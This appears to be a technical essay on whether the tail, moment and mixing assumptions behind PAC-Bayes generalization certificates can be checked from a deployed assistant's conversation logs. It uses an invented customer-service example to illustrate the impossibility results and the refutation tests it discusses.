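# Whether the Moment, Sub-Gaussian and Mixing Assumptions Behind PAC-Bayes Guarantees Can Be Verified for Deployed AI Systems

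## What a PAC-Bayes certificate assumes

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that turn a model's average error on a sample into an upper limit on its expected error on new data from the same source. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the limit holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, and within a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to an idea borrowed from Bayesian statistics, since the bounds compare a distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the data with one chosen afterwards. McAllester published the early bounds in 1998 and 1999. They assume bounded losses and independent observations, and need no other assumptions about the data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) attributes much of the recent interest in the bounds to their success with neural networks.

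Deployed AI systems often violate both conditions, because the loss from a mistake may have no upper limit and one conversation may depend on the one before it. Bounds exist for these cases too, but each contains a number that describes the process generating the data, either how heavy its tail is or how long its memory lasts. The sample does not determine that number, so whoever applies the bound has to assume it. The theorem can be correct even if nobody can check this assumption for a deployed system.

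### One assistant, 10,000 conversations

In an invented example, a company's assistant answers customers' questions about their orders, and the company has a log of 10,000 conversations. The loss of a conversation is what a wrong answer costs the company in dollars, such as a refund, a second delivery or an hour of staff time. A right answer costs nothing, so the loss is never negative, and for now it has no upper bound. The risk, which nobody observes, is the expected loss per conversation under the process that generates the conversations. The empirical risk is the average loss over the log.

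The company can choose among many versions of the assistant with different settings. The log is detailed enough to rerun any version on any logged question and calculate the loss from its answer. Before anyone opens the log, the company assigns the versions weights that sum to 1, called the prior. After studying the log, it shifts weight towards the versions that did well, and the new weights are the posterior. For each new conversation, the company then draws a version at random from the posterior.

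The KL divergence measures how far the posterior weights have moved from the prior weights. It is the posterior average of ln(posterior weight / prior weight), in nats. It is zero when the two sets of weights are equal, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on versions to which the prior gave little weight. With a uniform prior over N versions and a posterior that puts all its weight on one, it equals ln N.

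Suppose that the company's posterior has an empirical risk of $0.40 and a KL divergence of 47 nats from the prior. Fixing 68 yes-or-no choices that the prior left at even odds would give about the same divergence (68 × ln 2 ≈ 47.1). The company wants a certificate, which is a numerical upper bound on the risk, with a failure probability δ of 0.05. Since ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3, KL + ln(1/δ) is about 50.

### The sub-Gaussian bound in four steps

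Assume that the conversations are independent and that each version's loss is sub-Gaussian. This second assumption means that for some finite σ and every real t,

E exp(t(loss − risk)) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

The right-hand side is the exponential moment of a Gaussian variable with variance σ². The variance proxy is the smallest σ² for which the inequality holds. It is at least as large as the true variance and can be much larger.

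R is the risk of a version, r is its empirical risk, n is the number of conversations, and λ is a positive number that the company fixes before it sees the log. Alquier traces the following proof to Catoni.

1. Exponential moment. Take a single version and apply the sub-Gaussian inequality to each conversation with t = −λ/n. Independence lets the n factors multiply, which gives E exp(λ(R − r)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). This is the step that uses σ. It is also the step that uses independence.

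2. Average over the prior. The inequality holds for every version, so it holds for their prior-weighted average. Because the prior does not depend on the log, the average over versions and the expectation over logs can change places.

3. Change of measure. A formula of Donsker and Varadhan limits the posterior average of any function h of the version: it is at most KL plus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(h). With h = λ(R − r), this carries the result of the previous step from the prior to every posterior at once, at the price of the KL term.

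4. Markov's inequality. A non-negative variable exceeds 1/δ times its expectation with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of λ(R − r) is at most KL + λ²σ²/(2n) + ln(1/δ). Dividing by λ finishes the proof.

The result, with both risks averaged over the posterior, is

risk ≤ empirical risk + λσ²/(2n) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ.

(Alquier's printed theorem for sub-Gaussian losses has the square of his constant where his own derivation gives the constant itself. It looks like a misprint.)

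The steps after the first hold for any tail and any dependence, provided that something else bounds the exponential moment. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) is organised around this idea. Its basic theorem needs neither boundedness nor independence, which serve only to control one exponential moment. A dispute about whether a certificate's assumptions hold is therefore a dispute about step 1.

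Suppose someone at the company vouches for σ = $2, and the company fixed λ = 500. The second term is then 500 × 4 / 20,000 = $0.10, the third is 50/500 = $0.10, and the certificate comes to $0.60.

The choice of λ = 500 was lucky. It is the best value for this σ and this KL, √(2n × 50)/σ, but the KL depends on the log, which the company had not yet seen. Choosing λ after seeing the log is a known mistake unless the bound is adjusted for it. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) points to two earlier papers on sub-Gaussian losses that optimised λ this way without the adjustment. The paper's own bound has no λ to choose. It multiplies KL by 1.1 and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(10eπ²/δ), here about 8.6, so that 50 becomes 60.3. The margin becomes 2 × √(2 × 60.3/10,000) ≈ $0.22 and the certificate $0.62, an increase of only two cents. The bound still needs σ, and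 the margin is proportional to it.

If the loss is bounded, σ doesn't have to be estimated. For a loss between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality gives the sub-Gaussian property with σ = C/2 for any distribution. If the company's terms cap what it pays for a wrong answer at $20, and the loss counts only what it pays, then σ = $10. With λ = 100 the two terms are 100 × 100 / 20,000 = $0.50 and 50/100 = $0.50, and the certificate is $1.40. That is more than twice the $0.60 that the company got by vouching for σ = $2, but now it has to vouch only for the cap.

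### Losses that cannot be negative

The company can do without the sub-Gaussian assumption even if it has no cap, because its losses are never below zero. For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Put x = t × loss for a positive t, take expectations, and use 1 + y ≤ exp(y). The result is

E exp(t(risk − loss)) ≤ exp(t²M/2),

where M is a moment bound: an assumed upper limit on the expected squared loss. This is the very inequality that step 1 needs, with M in the place of σ². The remaining steps do not change, and they lead to

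risk ≤ empirical risk + λM/(2n) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ,

a second-moment bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a relative of it, also for losses with a bounded second moment, that leaves no λ to fix.

The derivation does not use the exponential moment of the loss itself, E exp(t × loss), which may be infinite. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) calls a loss heavy-tailed if some moment of it (the expected value of some power) is finite but no exponential moment is. The log-normal distribution, a common model for costs, has finite moments of every order but is heavy-tailed in this sense, so it is not sub-Gaussian for any σ.

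So weak an assumption suffices because a certificate fails only when the sample understates the risk. One enormous loss in the log makes the empirical risk too high, which leaves the certificate loose but still true. A loss that cannot fall below zero can pull the average only a limited distance below its expectation. In *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026) explain that for heavy tails the probability that the average lands far above its expectation may shrink only polynomially with the sample size, while the probability that it lands far below shrinks exponentially. They credit the one-sided result for averages to Aminian (2026), whose result requires only a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite.

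Other papers also obtain bounds from a finite second moment, using different methods. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) defines its constant using only the left-side exponential moment and proves that, for non-negative losses, a finite second moment makes this constant finite. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) assumes a finite second moment conditional on the past and uses a one-sided Bernstein inequality.

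In the example, the switch raises the certificate only from $0.60 to $0.62. The expected squared loss is the variance plus the square of the risk, so if σ = $2 was right and no version's risk exceeds $1, M is at most 4 + 1 = 5 squared dollars. With the best λ, about 447, the margin is √(2 × 5 × 50/10,000) ≈ $0.22. The gap widens when the risk is large compared with the spread, since the raw second moment can then be far bigger than the variance, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues warn. Still, for dollar costs there seems to be little reason to prefer defending a variance proxy.

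M limits how much losses missing from the log can add to the risk. An accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per conversation has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 10,000 independent conversations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, events of probability q contribute at most √(qM) to the risk. With M = 5, that is √0.0005, a little over two cents. This limit comes entirely from M, because a log without the accident provides no evidence of what it would cost.

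### Which versions the constant must cover

Step 2 averages over every version that the prior gives weight to, so in the plain form of the theorem the constant must hold for all of them. That includes versions the company would never release, such as one that promises a free telephone to anyone who asks. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state their tail conditions for all models.

Alquier remarks that the exponential moment need only be controlled on average under the prior, and the constant in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* is averaged in this way. This relaxes the assumption only a little, because the average is of exponentials. Suppose that σ is $2 for nearly all versions but $4 for a set of versions with a total prior weight of one in a million, and that their losses are as spread out as σ = $4 allows. At λ = 500, the exponential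 moment is exp(50) for the ordinary versions and exp(200) for the odd ones. One millionth of exp(200) is still about exp(186), far more than the ordinary versions contribute. The second term of the bound rises from 50/500 = $0.10 to 186/500 ≈ $0.37, and the certificate from $0.60 to $0.87. Choosing λ to suit this mixture, at about 213, lowers the certificate to $0.74. For the odd versions to add little to the bound at λ = 500, their prior weight would have to be below about exp(−150).

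Much of this worry goes away if the company has a single version, fixed before it collected the log. The prior and posterior then both put all their weight on that version, so the KL is zero and the bound becomes an ordinary test-set bound. The best λ no longer depends on the data, and the margin is σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) = 2 × √(6/10,000) ≈ $0.05, for a certificate of $0.45. With σ = C/2, this is the formula Alquier derives for one fixed predictor before introducing PAC-Bayes. This case covers an operator who evaluates a finished system on fresh traffic. The bound still requires a value for σ, and although that value now has to be right for only one version, the test set does not supply it, just as the training set did not.

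### Conversations that depend on one another

Step 1 also assumed that the conversations are independent, which may not be true of a log of real ones. For example, forty customers might write in the same hour because a courier lost a van, or a fault in the order database might spoil many answers in a row. Ten thousand conversations correlated in this way carry less information than ten thousand independent ones.

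Mixing coefficients measure how much less. Each compares events in the past, up to some moment, with events at least k conversations later.

- α(k) is the largest gap between the probability that a past event and a later event both happen and the product of their separate probabilities.
- β(k) takes, for each possible past, the largest amount by which knowing that past changes the probability of a later event, and averages this amount over pasts.
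- φ(k) takes the worst past in place of the average one.

All of them are zero under independence, and bounds for dependent data usually assume that one of them shrinks at some rate as k grows. They can differ even for the same pair of events. Suppose the past event "the database was faulty" has probability 0.10, the later event "the answer is wrong" has probability 0.20, and both happen together with probability 0.05. Under independence, the joint probability would be 0.02, so α is at least 0.03. Given the fault, the chance of a wrong answer is 0.50, which is 0.30 above its overall probability, so φ is at least 0.30. Without the fault, the chance is about 0.167, which is 0.033 below the overall probability, so β is at least 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.06. A small φ implies a small β, and a small β implies a small α. The reverse implications don't hold, so a bound that requires only α-mixing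 makes a weaker assumption.

A Markov chain is a process whose future depends on its past only through its present state. A more convenient constant for Markov chains is the pseudo-spectral gap γ, the largest value of (1 − λₖ)/k over all k ≥ 1. Here λₖ is the largest eigenvalue, other than the eigenvalue 1 that every chain has, of the combined transition rule for k steps forwards in time and k steps backwards. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and a larger gap means that the chain forgets its state faster.

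Suppose the order database is the only source of dependence in the log. If it is working during one conversation, it is broken by the next with probability 0.01, and if it is broken, it recovers by the next with probability 0.04. It is therefore broken 20% of the time, and each outage lasts 25 conversations on average. The second eigenvalue of this chain is 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95, and γ = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

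Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound for losses between 0 and c when the inputs form a stationary Markov chain (one whose distribution does not change over time) and each label depends only on the current input. After a change of variable in λ it reads

risk ≤ empirical risk + 2λc²(1 + 1/(nγ))/(nγ − 10λ) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The theorem uses nγ where a sample size would normally appear. This is an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the actual ones. For the company, it is 10,000 × 0.0975 = 975. With the $20 cap and the best λ, a little over 7, the margin is about $13.30, compared with $1.00 for independent conversations. The gap γ explains only part of this increase. Setting γ = 1 in the same formula still gives a margin of about $4.05, because the inequality for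 Markov chains behind the theorem has larger constants than Hoeffding's. The dependence accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3, roughly 1/√γ.

A positive pseudo-spectral gap is a weaker condition than the older ones. The mixing time of a chain is the number of steps after which its distribution is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), from any starting state. Karagulyan and Alquier cite a result that γ is at least 1/(2 × mixing time). The database chain has a mixing time of 23 steps, which guarantees a gap of only 0.022, while the true gap is 0.0975. Some chains have a positive gap but no finite mixing time, and for those φ never falls to zero. Karagulyan and Alquier know of no direct relation between the gap and β.

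When losses are both unbounded and dependent, the constants multiply. Alquier gives a bound for predicting a time series from its previous value under squared error. It assumes that the sixth moment of the series is at most one constant and that the sum of the cube roots of its α coefficients is at most another. The margin contains the product of the second constant and a power of the first. The bound also replaces the KL with a chi-square divergence, which is never smaller than the KL and often far larger. It depends on 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05, while the earlier bounds depend on ln(1/δ), which is about 3.

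### Four meanings of "verified"

Karagulyan and Alquier illustrate the risk of assuming a constant. If someone assumes that γ is above 0.1, the certificate is invalid when γ is actually 0.05, and valid but needlessly pessimistic when it is 0.9. The obvious remedy is to verify the constant, but people use "verify" to mean at least four different things.

The most demanding way to verify the constant is to bound it from the data with finite-sample validity. The company computes a number from the log that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, is at least as conservative as the true constant. This guarantee has to hold at n = 10,000 for every process in a stated class. The company can then use the number in its certificate and add the failure probabilities, so if δ and δ′ are both 0.05, the result holds with probability at least 0.90. Karagulyan and Alquier give such a bound for the pseudo-spectral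 gap of Markov chains with finitely many states. The class remains an assumption, so someone still has to argue that the log is a stationary Markov chain.

A consistent estimate is weaker than a confidence bound. It converges to the true constant as the log grows without limit, but it may come with no bound on the error at 10,000 conversations or any other size. Khaleghi and Lugosi give consistent estimators for the α- and β-mixing coefficients of fairly general processes, but Karagulyan and Alquier decline to use them because they have no confidence intervals and so cannot go into a certificate. The difference is easy to miss in practice because both procedures produce a number.

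The constant may also be one that somebody tested and did not reject. The company might test the claim "σ is at most $2" at the 5% level and find no evidence against it. The 5% limits how often such a test rejects a true claim. The certificate fails when a false claim passes, and how often that happens depends on how the claim is false. For the accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000, 37% of logs contain no accident, and on those logs any test that uses only the log passes the claim as often as it would if such accidents never happened.

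Finally, a constant can be guaranteed by design. The $20 cap gives σ = $10 because the payment code blocks larger sums, and an auditor can check this by reading the code and the terms of service, without using the log. Design can also guarantee independence, if the company draws the conversations it scores at random from a larger archive and limits its claim to that archive. A design can fail through a bug or an exception that a manager granted, and it guarantees only what it controls. The cap limits what the company pays out for a wrong answer, but if the loss is meant to include customers who never come back, the cap does not bound that part.

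## The case that no sample can confirm a tail bound

If losses have no upper limit, no calculation on the company's log, however long the log is, can give an upper bound on the second moment or the variance proxy that is valid in finite samples. An accident too rare to appear in the log is one example of this problem. The central result is seventy years old and concerns means, so it applies directly to certificates, which are upper bounds on a mean.

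### Bahadur and Savage's theorem

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, consider any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member. The distributions with finite variance form such a class, as do those with finite moments of every order.

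The theorem applies to any procedure that turns a sample into a number between fixed limits, such as the probability with which a test rejects a claim. The range of the procedure's expected output, over all members of the class with mean m, has the same two endpoints for every m. So a test that rejects "the mean is zero" at most 5% of the time when it is true also rejects it at most 5% of the time when it is false. An interval procedure that always returns finite limits contains the true mean, for some members of the class, with probability arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem also covers samplers who decide after each observation whether to continue, so collecting conversations until the evidence looks sufficient doesn't help.

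The company's losses are never negative, so its class does not contain every real mean, but the part of the theorem that matters for certificates still holds. To prove this, suppose a procedure computes an upper limit U from a log of n independent conversations, and that the risk is at most U with probability at least 1 − δ for every process with non-negative losses and a finite mean. Let P be any such process and B any dollar amount.

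1. Build a second process Q. With probability 1 − τ a conversation behaves as it does under P, and with probability τ it costs z dollars. The risk under Q is (1 − τ) × (risk under P) + τz.

2. However small τ is, choose z so large that the risk under Q is above B.

3. Under Q, a limit at or below B is wrong. The procedure is valid for Q, so U ≤ B with probability at most δ.

4. With probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, a log from Q contains no loss of the new kind, and it then has exactly the distribution of a log from P. So (1 − τ)ⁿ times the probability of U ≤ B under P is at most δ.

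5. Let τ shrink towards zero and let z grow to compensate. The factor (1 − τ)ⁿ tends to 1, so under P, too, U ≤ B has probability at most δ.

Since B was arbitrary, U is infinite with probability at least 1 − δ, even if every conversation under P has zero loss. At δ = 0.05, a procedure that ignores the log and returns infinity 95% of the time and zero otherwise is just as valid.

### A $100,000 loss that is not in the log

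Suppose the company's average loss of $0.40 came from 400 wrong answers that cost $10 each, while the other 9,600 conversations cost nothing. The average squared loss is then 4 squared dollars, and the standard deviation is about $1.96. This breakdown and the accident described next are invented.

One process that could have produced this log gives a $10 loss with probability 0.04 and no loss otherwise. A second process is the same except that, with probability 1 in 100,000, the assistant confirms a wholesale order with the decimal point in the wrong place and the company loses $100,000. This raises the risk by $100,000 × 0.00001 = $1, from $0.40 to $1.40. The probability that a log of 10,000 conversations contains no such accident is 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90. The two processes cannot be told apart from such a log, and the certificates are still $0.60 (from σ = $2) and $0.62 (from M = 5), less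 than half the second process's risk.

The same construction can produce any risk. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives the general form. If the extra loss occurs with probability 1 − a^(1/n) on each draw, a sample of n misses it with probability a. Dividing the desired mean by 1 − a^(1/n) then gives the size of the loss.

The usual textbook upper limit is the average plus 1.645 standard errors, here $0.43. It should fail for 5% of logs, but for the accident process it fails for about 90% of them. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, under which the failure rate for each fixed process tends to 5% as the log grows. The log length needed to get close to 5% depends on the process, and no length is enough for every process. The company would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the accident at least once, and a log of that length would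 probably still miss an accident with probability 1 in 10 million.

The log does give an upper bound on how often an unseen event happens. If an event that the company named in advance never occurs in 10,000 independent conversations, its probability is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the company capped the loss at $20, an event that rare would add at most 0.6 cents to the risk, but without a cap it could add any amount.

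A manager might object that no conversation can cost $100,000, because the assistant has no authority to confirm wholesale orders. This may well be true, and it would rule out the accident process. But the company would learn it from the people who set the assistant's permissions. The theorem shows only that the log can't replace such knowledge.

### The second moment and the variance proxy

Only the second step of the proof used the fact that the unknown quantity was a mean. The proof also works for any quantity that grows without limit as z grows with τ fixed.

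The second moment is such a quantity, since the extra loss adds τz² to it. In the example, it rises from 4 to about 100,004 squared dollars, while the company has vouched for M = 5.

The variance proxy is another. For any positive t, the event of a loss z contributes τ exp(t(z − risk)) to the exponential moment of the centred loss, so the whole moment is at least that large. By the definition of the proxy it is also at most exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing t = 2 ln(1/τ)/(z − risk) gives

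σ² ≥ (z − risk)²/(2 ln(1/τ)).

For the accident, the right-hand side is about 10¹⁰/23, or 434 million squared dollars, so σ is at least $20,800 or so. The company assumed $2. (The loss is still sub-Gaussian, because it has a maximum. The variance proxy is finite but useless.)

Chen (2023) remarks in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the original argument also makes the variance "uncontrollable", meaning that no finite upper limit computed from data holds with any fixed positive probability across the whole class. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 50%, or to 1%, therefore doesn't help.

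The company could get an upper limit on M from the log if it assumed something else, such as a limit on the fourth moment. But it would then have to justify that limit, and the accident raises the fourth moment by 0.00001 × 100,000⁴ = 10¹⁵. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes similarly that the variance bound can be weakened in various ways, but each requires another moment bound. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals for a mean that are valid at every sample size and approach the textbook interval as the sample grows, but it also needs moment conditions to avoid Bahadur and Savage's result.

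### Estimating a proxy that has a known ceiling

Even if someone guarantees that the losses are sub-Gaussian and supplies a ceiling on the proxy, no estimator of the actual proxy is uniformly consistent. Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, show that over all distributions whose proxy is at most a given ceiling, the worst-case expected error of the best possible estimator does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The log therefore can't be used across the whole class to show that the actual proxy is well below the ceiling and so tighten the certificate.

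The proof compares two distributions. The first takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability and has a variance proxy of 1. The second does the same, except that with probability 1/n it takes a value of +a or −a instead, where a is at most 2√(ln n). For n = 10,000, the largest a is about 6.1, which raises the variance by less than 0.4% but raises the proxy from 1 to at least 1.85. About 37% of samples of size n from the second distribution contain no rare value, and these are indistinguishable from samples from the first.

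Knowing the range of the data helps, but the error still shrinks slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error shrinks like 1/√(ln n) over a class containing every distribution on [−1, 1]. They remark that the rate is the same for the distributions on [−1, 1] alone, which seems too strong for σ². The proof uses rare values outside the interval, and rescaling them to fit shrinks the gap between the two proxies to order 1/ln n or less.

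With the company's $20 cap, the 1/√(ln n) rate does apply to σ itself. Suppose one process never costs anything and another costs $20 with probability 1/n. By the lower bound on σ² above, the second process has a σ of at least about $4.66 at n = 10,000 and $3.80 at n = 1,000,000. At either sample size, about 37% of its logs contain no loss and so look the same as logs from the first process. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the uncertainty about σ only from $4.66 to $3.80, and the cap alone already guarantees that σ is at most $10.

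Liu and colleagues' own estimator starts from the function

L(t) = (2/t²) ln E exp(t × centred loss),

whose largest value over all t is the variance proxy. The obvious estimate replaces the expectation with the sample average and maximises over t. At large t, however, the largest observation dominates the average, and the result becomes erratic once t is of order √(ln n). They therefore search only up to |t| = (ln n)^c, for some c below 1/2. In their simulations with normal data and samples of 400 to 12,800, the error of this truncated estimator fell roughly like n^(−1/2), and that of the untruncated one like n^(−1/4).

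The truncated estimate is consistent for every sub-Gaussian distribution, but its convergence rate depends on the distribution. For an equal mixture of normals with variances 1 and 2, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only that the error shrinks like a power of 1/ln n. They also derive a confidence interval that is valid in the limit, but acknowledge that its conditions are hard to check in practice.

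If the data are not sub-Gaussian, the estimate of σ² grows without limit as the sample does, and faster for heavier tails. Liu and colleagues offer this growth as a diagnostic. Even a single observation can make the estimate large. If it lies at a distance Δ from the average, and Δ is at least 2 ln n divided by the search limit c, the estimate is at least Δ²/(2 ln n). With c = 1/4 and losses in dollars, one loss $100 above the average in a log of 10,000 makes the estimated σ at least $23.

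The estimator is already useful on the company's log. It returns a σ of about $3.80, nearly double the $2 that someone vouched for, because a $10 cost that occurs 4% of the time has a variance proxy well above its variance. But it would return the same $3.80 if the process could also produce the $100,000 accident, as long as that accident had not happened yet. The result that the estimator diverges applies only to logs that grow without end.

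### A good estimate without an error bar

Robust statistics may seem to offer a way out, since it contains methods that estimate the mean of heavy-tailed data well without knowing the variance. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, study how far such methods can go. A standard one, the median of means, splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the variance is finite and δ is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most a constant times

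standard deviation × √((1 + ln(1/δ))/n).

This is nearly the accuracy that normal data would allow. Devroye and colleagues prove that a single estimator can achieve it for a whole range of δ if the variance is known up to a constant factor, but that none can do so for all distributions with finite variance.

The guarantee also covers the accident process. The standard deviation of that process is about $316, so at δ = 0.05 the error may be as large as a constant times $6.30 (≈ $316 × √(4/10,000)). On a log without the accident, the median of means is about $0.40, which is $1 below the true risk and well within that error. But the company can't use the guarantee to calculate an upper limit on the risk, because it doesn't know the true standard deviation and would estimate it from such a log as $1.96.

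*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) defines the effective mass, which is the share of the variance that comes from observations of moderate size. An observation's squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, is a variable v with expectation 1. The effective mass is the largest number m between 0 and 1 for which the observations with v ≤ nm/ln(1/δ) contribute at least m to that expectation. The effective sample size is n × m.

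If someone supplies a lower bound m on the effective mass, and nm is at least a constant times ln(1/δ), Hammouda and colleagues can construct an interval for the mean that needs no knowledge of the variance. Its length is at most a constant times

standard deviation × √(ln(1/δ)/(nm)).

Without the accident, the company's process has an effective mass of 1, and all 10,000 conversations count. With the accident, ordinary conversations account for only about 5 of the 100,000 squared dollars of variance, and the accident itself is too extreme to pass the cut-off. The effective mass is therefore about 0.00005, and the effective sample size is about half a conversation. But 90% of logs from the process with the accident look exactly like logs from the process without it, so the company cannot calculate from its log which effective sample size it has.

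Hammouda and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an interval procedure is valid for every process with effective mass at least m, its intervals must have a length of the order above, even when the data come from a process with a larger effective mass. The length therefore depends on the worst process that the company can't rule out.

The lower bound from Hammouda and colleagues uses two mixtures that share a large normal component and differ only in a rare one with weight ln(1/δ)/n. For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the weight is about 1.5%, or three observations on average. In one mixture the rare observations are extreme and pull the mean to zero, while in the other they equal zero and hardly move it. About 5% of samples contain no rare observations, and those samples are identically distributed under both mixtures, so a procedure with a 5% failure allowance cannot reliably separate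 them. An analyst who deletes three odd points among 200 as outliers changes the mean being estimated, because those points belong to the population. Hammouda and colleagues argue that such populations are realistic, and cite insurance portfolios with very rare catastrophic claims and GPS receivers that occasionally lose their satellites.

They also ran simulations on mixtures with effective masses of about 1, 0.25 and 0.1. As the effective mass fell, Student's t interval and an interval by Devroye and colleagues missed the true mean more often than they should. They always computed the new interval assuming an effective mass of at least 0.25, and its miss rate stayed within the allowed level even at 0.1, where the theorem no longer guarantees this.

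The variance behaves similarly. Hammouda and colleagues compute it within blocks and take the median. With high probability, this estimate lies between m/4 times and 10 times the true variance, and no estimator can remove the dependence on m. Only the lower end of this range contains m, so dividing the estimate by 10 gives a lower limit on the variance that is valid for every process with finite variance, given a long enough log. An upper limit requires somebody to assume a value for m.

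### How to refute a claimed bound

Because lower limits exist, a company that claims "the mean squared loss is at most M" can be proved wrong. The test imagines a gambler who bets against the claim. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction t of it on each conversation, where t is between 0 and 1. With X = loss²/M, each conversation multiplies the gambler's money by

1 − t + tX.

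The factor is never negative, because X isn't. If the claim is true, X has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the factor. For independent conversations, the expected value of the product of the factors is also at most 1. The test rejects the claim if the gambler ends with 20 units or more, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most 5% when the claim is true. The test is valid at every sample size and assumes nothing about the tail.

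The gambler has to choose t before seeing the log, but Zhu and Duchi (2026) prove in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a test can use the best t in hindsight. The reciprocal of the largest product over all t is a valid p-value, meaning that when the claim is true, it falls to 5% or below at most 5% of the time, and likewise for any other level. Wang and Zhao conjectured this in 2003. The proof doesn't require full independence, only that the expected value of each X, given all the others, is at most 1.

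On the company's log with M = 5, X is 20 for the 400 wrong answers and 0 for the rest. The average of X is 0.8, so every positive t gives a product below 1, and the p-value is 1. With M = 3, the best t is about 0.01 and the product is about 6 million, so the test decisively rejects M = 3. At the 5% level it rejects every M below about 3.54, so 3.54 is a valid 95% lower limit on the second moment. If one of the free conversations had cost $1,000, the largest product for M = 5 would be about 36, and the test would reject M = 5 too.

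A similar bet works against a claimed variance proxy. The gambler pairs up the conversations and takes the difference D between the two losses in each pair, so the unknown risk cancels. If the proxy is at most σ², then for any fixed t, exp(tD − t²σ²) has an expected value of at most 1, so it can replace X. With σ = $2, t = 0.5 and a stake of 5% on each pair, the 5,000 pairs from the company's log would multiply the gambler's money by roughly e⁹². The claim that σ is $2 is therefore false for this log, although $2 is above the standard deviation of $1.96 and probably looked cautious to whoever made the claim.

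Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Under the accident process, the true second moment is about 20,000 times the claimed M = 5, yet the claim still passes on about 90% of logs. When the accident happens, the test rejects the claim, but the company has already lost $100,000.

A cleverer test would do no better. Zhu and Duchi show that, without tail assumptions, detecting a violation depends on how far the true distribution is from the nearest one that satisfies the claim, measured by squared Hellinger distance. If this squared distance is far below 1/n, no test has appreciably more power than its false-alarm rate. If it is far above 1/n, their tests detect the violation almost surely. Here, removing the accident gives a distribution that satisfies M = 5. Its squared distance from the true distribution is about 0.000005, one twentieth of 1/n.

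Passing the test is evidence against violations caused by common losses. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 cost an extra $100, which would raise the second moment to about 14. A log of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten such losses, and the test would almost certainly reject M = 5. So if the test passes, the company can reasonably rule out losses of about that size and frequency. A pass provides little evidence about events that occur less than about 3 times in 10,000 conversations.

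### Testing whether a moment is finite at all

One can instead test only whether the second moment is finite, whatever its size. As the log grows, the average squared loss converges if the moment is finite and grows without limit if it is infinite, and tests can use this difference. But this behavior holds only in the limit, so at any fixed sample size a test can establish neither that the moment is finite nor that it is infinite.

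Suppose first that the null hypothesis is that the second moment is infinite, and that the test has a 5% significance level. Take any well-behaved process and add a tiny probability τ of a loss drawn from a distribution with an infinite second moment. This mixture satisfies the null hypothesis, so the test may reject it at most 5% of the time. But for a log of fixed length, when τ is small enough, the mixture almost always produces the same log as the well-behaved process. Letting τ shrink to zero shows that the test also rejects the well-behaved process at most 5% of the time.

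Now suppose the null hypothesis is that the second moment is finite. Let the probability that a loss exceeds x dollars be x^(−1.5) for every x above 1, so that the second moment is infinite. Capping these losses at $1 million makes the second moment finite, about 4,000 squared dollars. A loss exceeds the cap with probability one in a billion, so capping changes a log of 10,000 conversations with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. A test that wrongly rejects the capped process at most 5% of the time can therefore reject the uncapped one at most about 5.001% of the time. The company can use its log to refute the claim that the second moment is at most 3 squared dollars, but not the claim that it is finite.

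## The case that no single record can confirm a mixing rate

Capping the loss settles the questions about tails, but a bound for dependent data still needs a number for how quickly the dependence fades. In *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) complain that researchers studying learning from time series assume mixing and never test it. They list risk bounds for several kinds of learning algorithm that require the β coefficients to shrink and their values to be known, and they write that this knowledge is "never available".

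One example is Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bound for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when one training example changes. The proof cuts the log into μ blocks separated by gaps of a steps. The probability that the risk and the empirical risk differ by more than a chosen amount is at most a computable term plus β(a) × (μ − 1). With 100 blocks, a β(a) of 0.0001 adds about 0.01 to the failure probability. A β(a) of 0.01 adds 0.99, which makes the bound useless.

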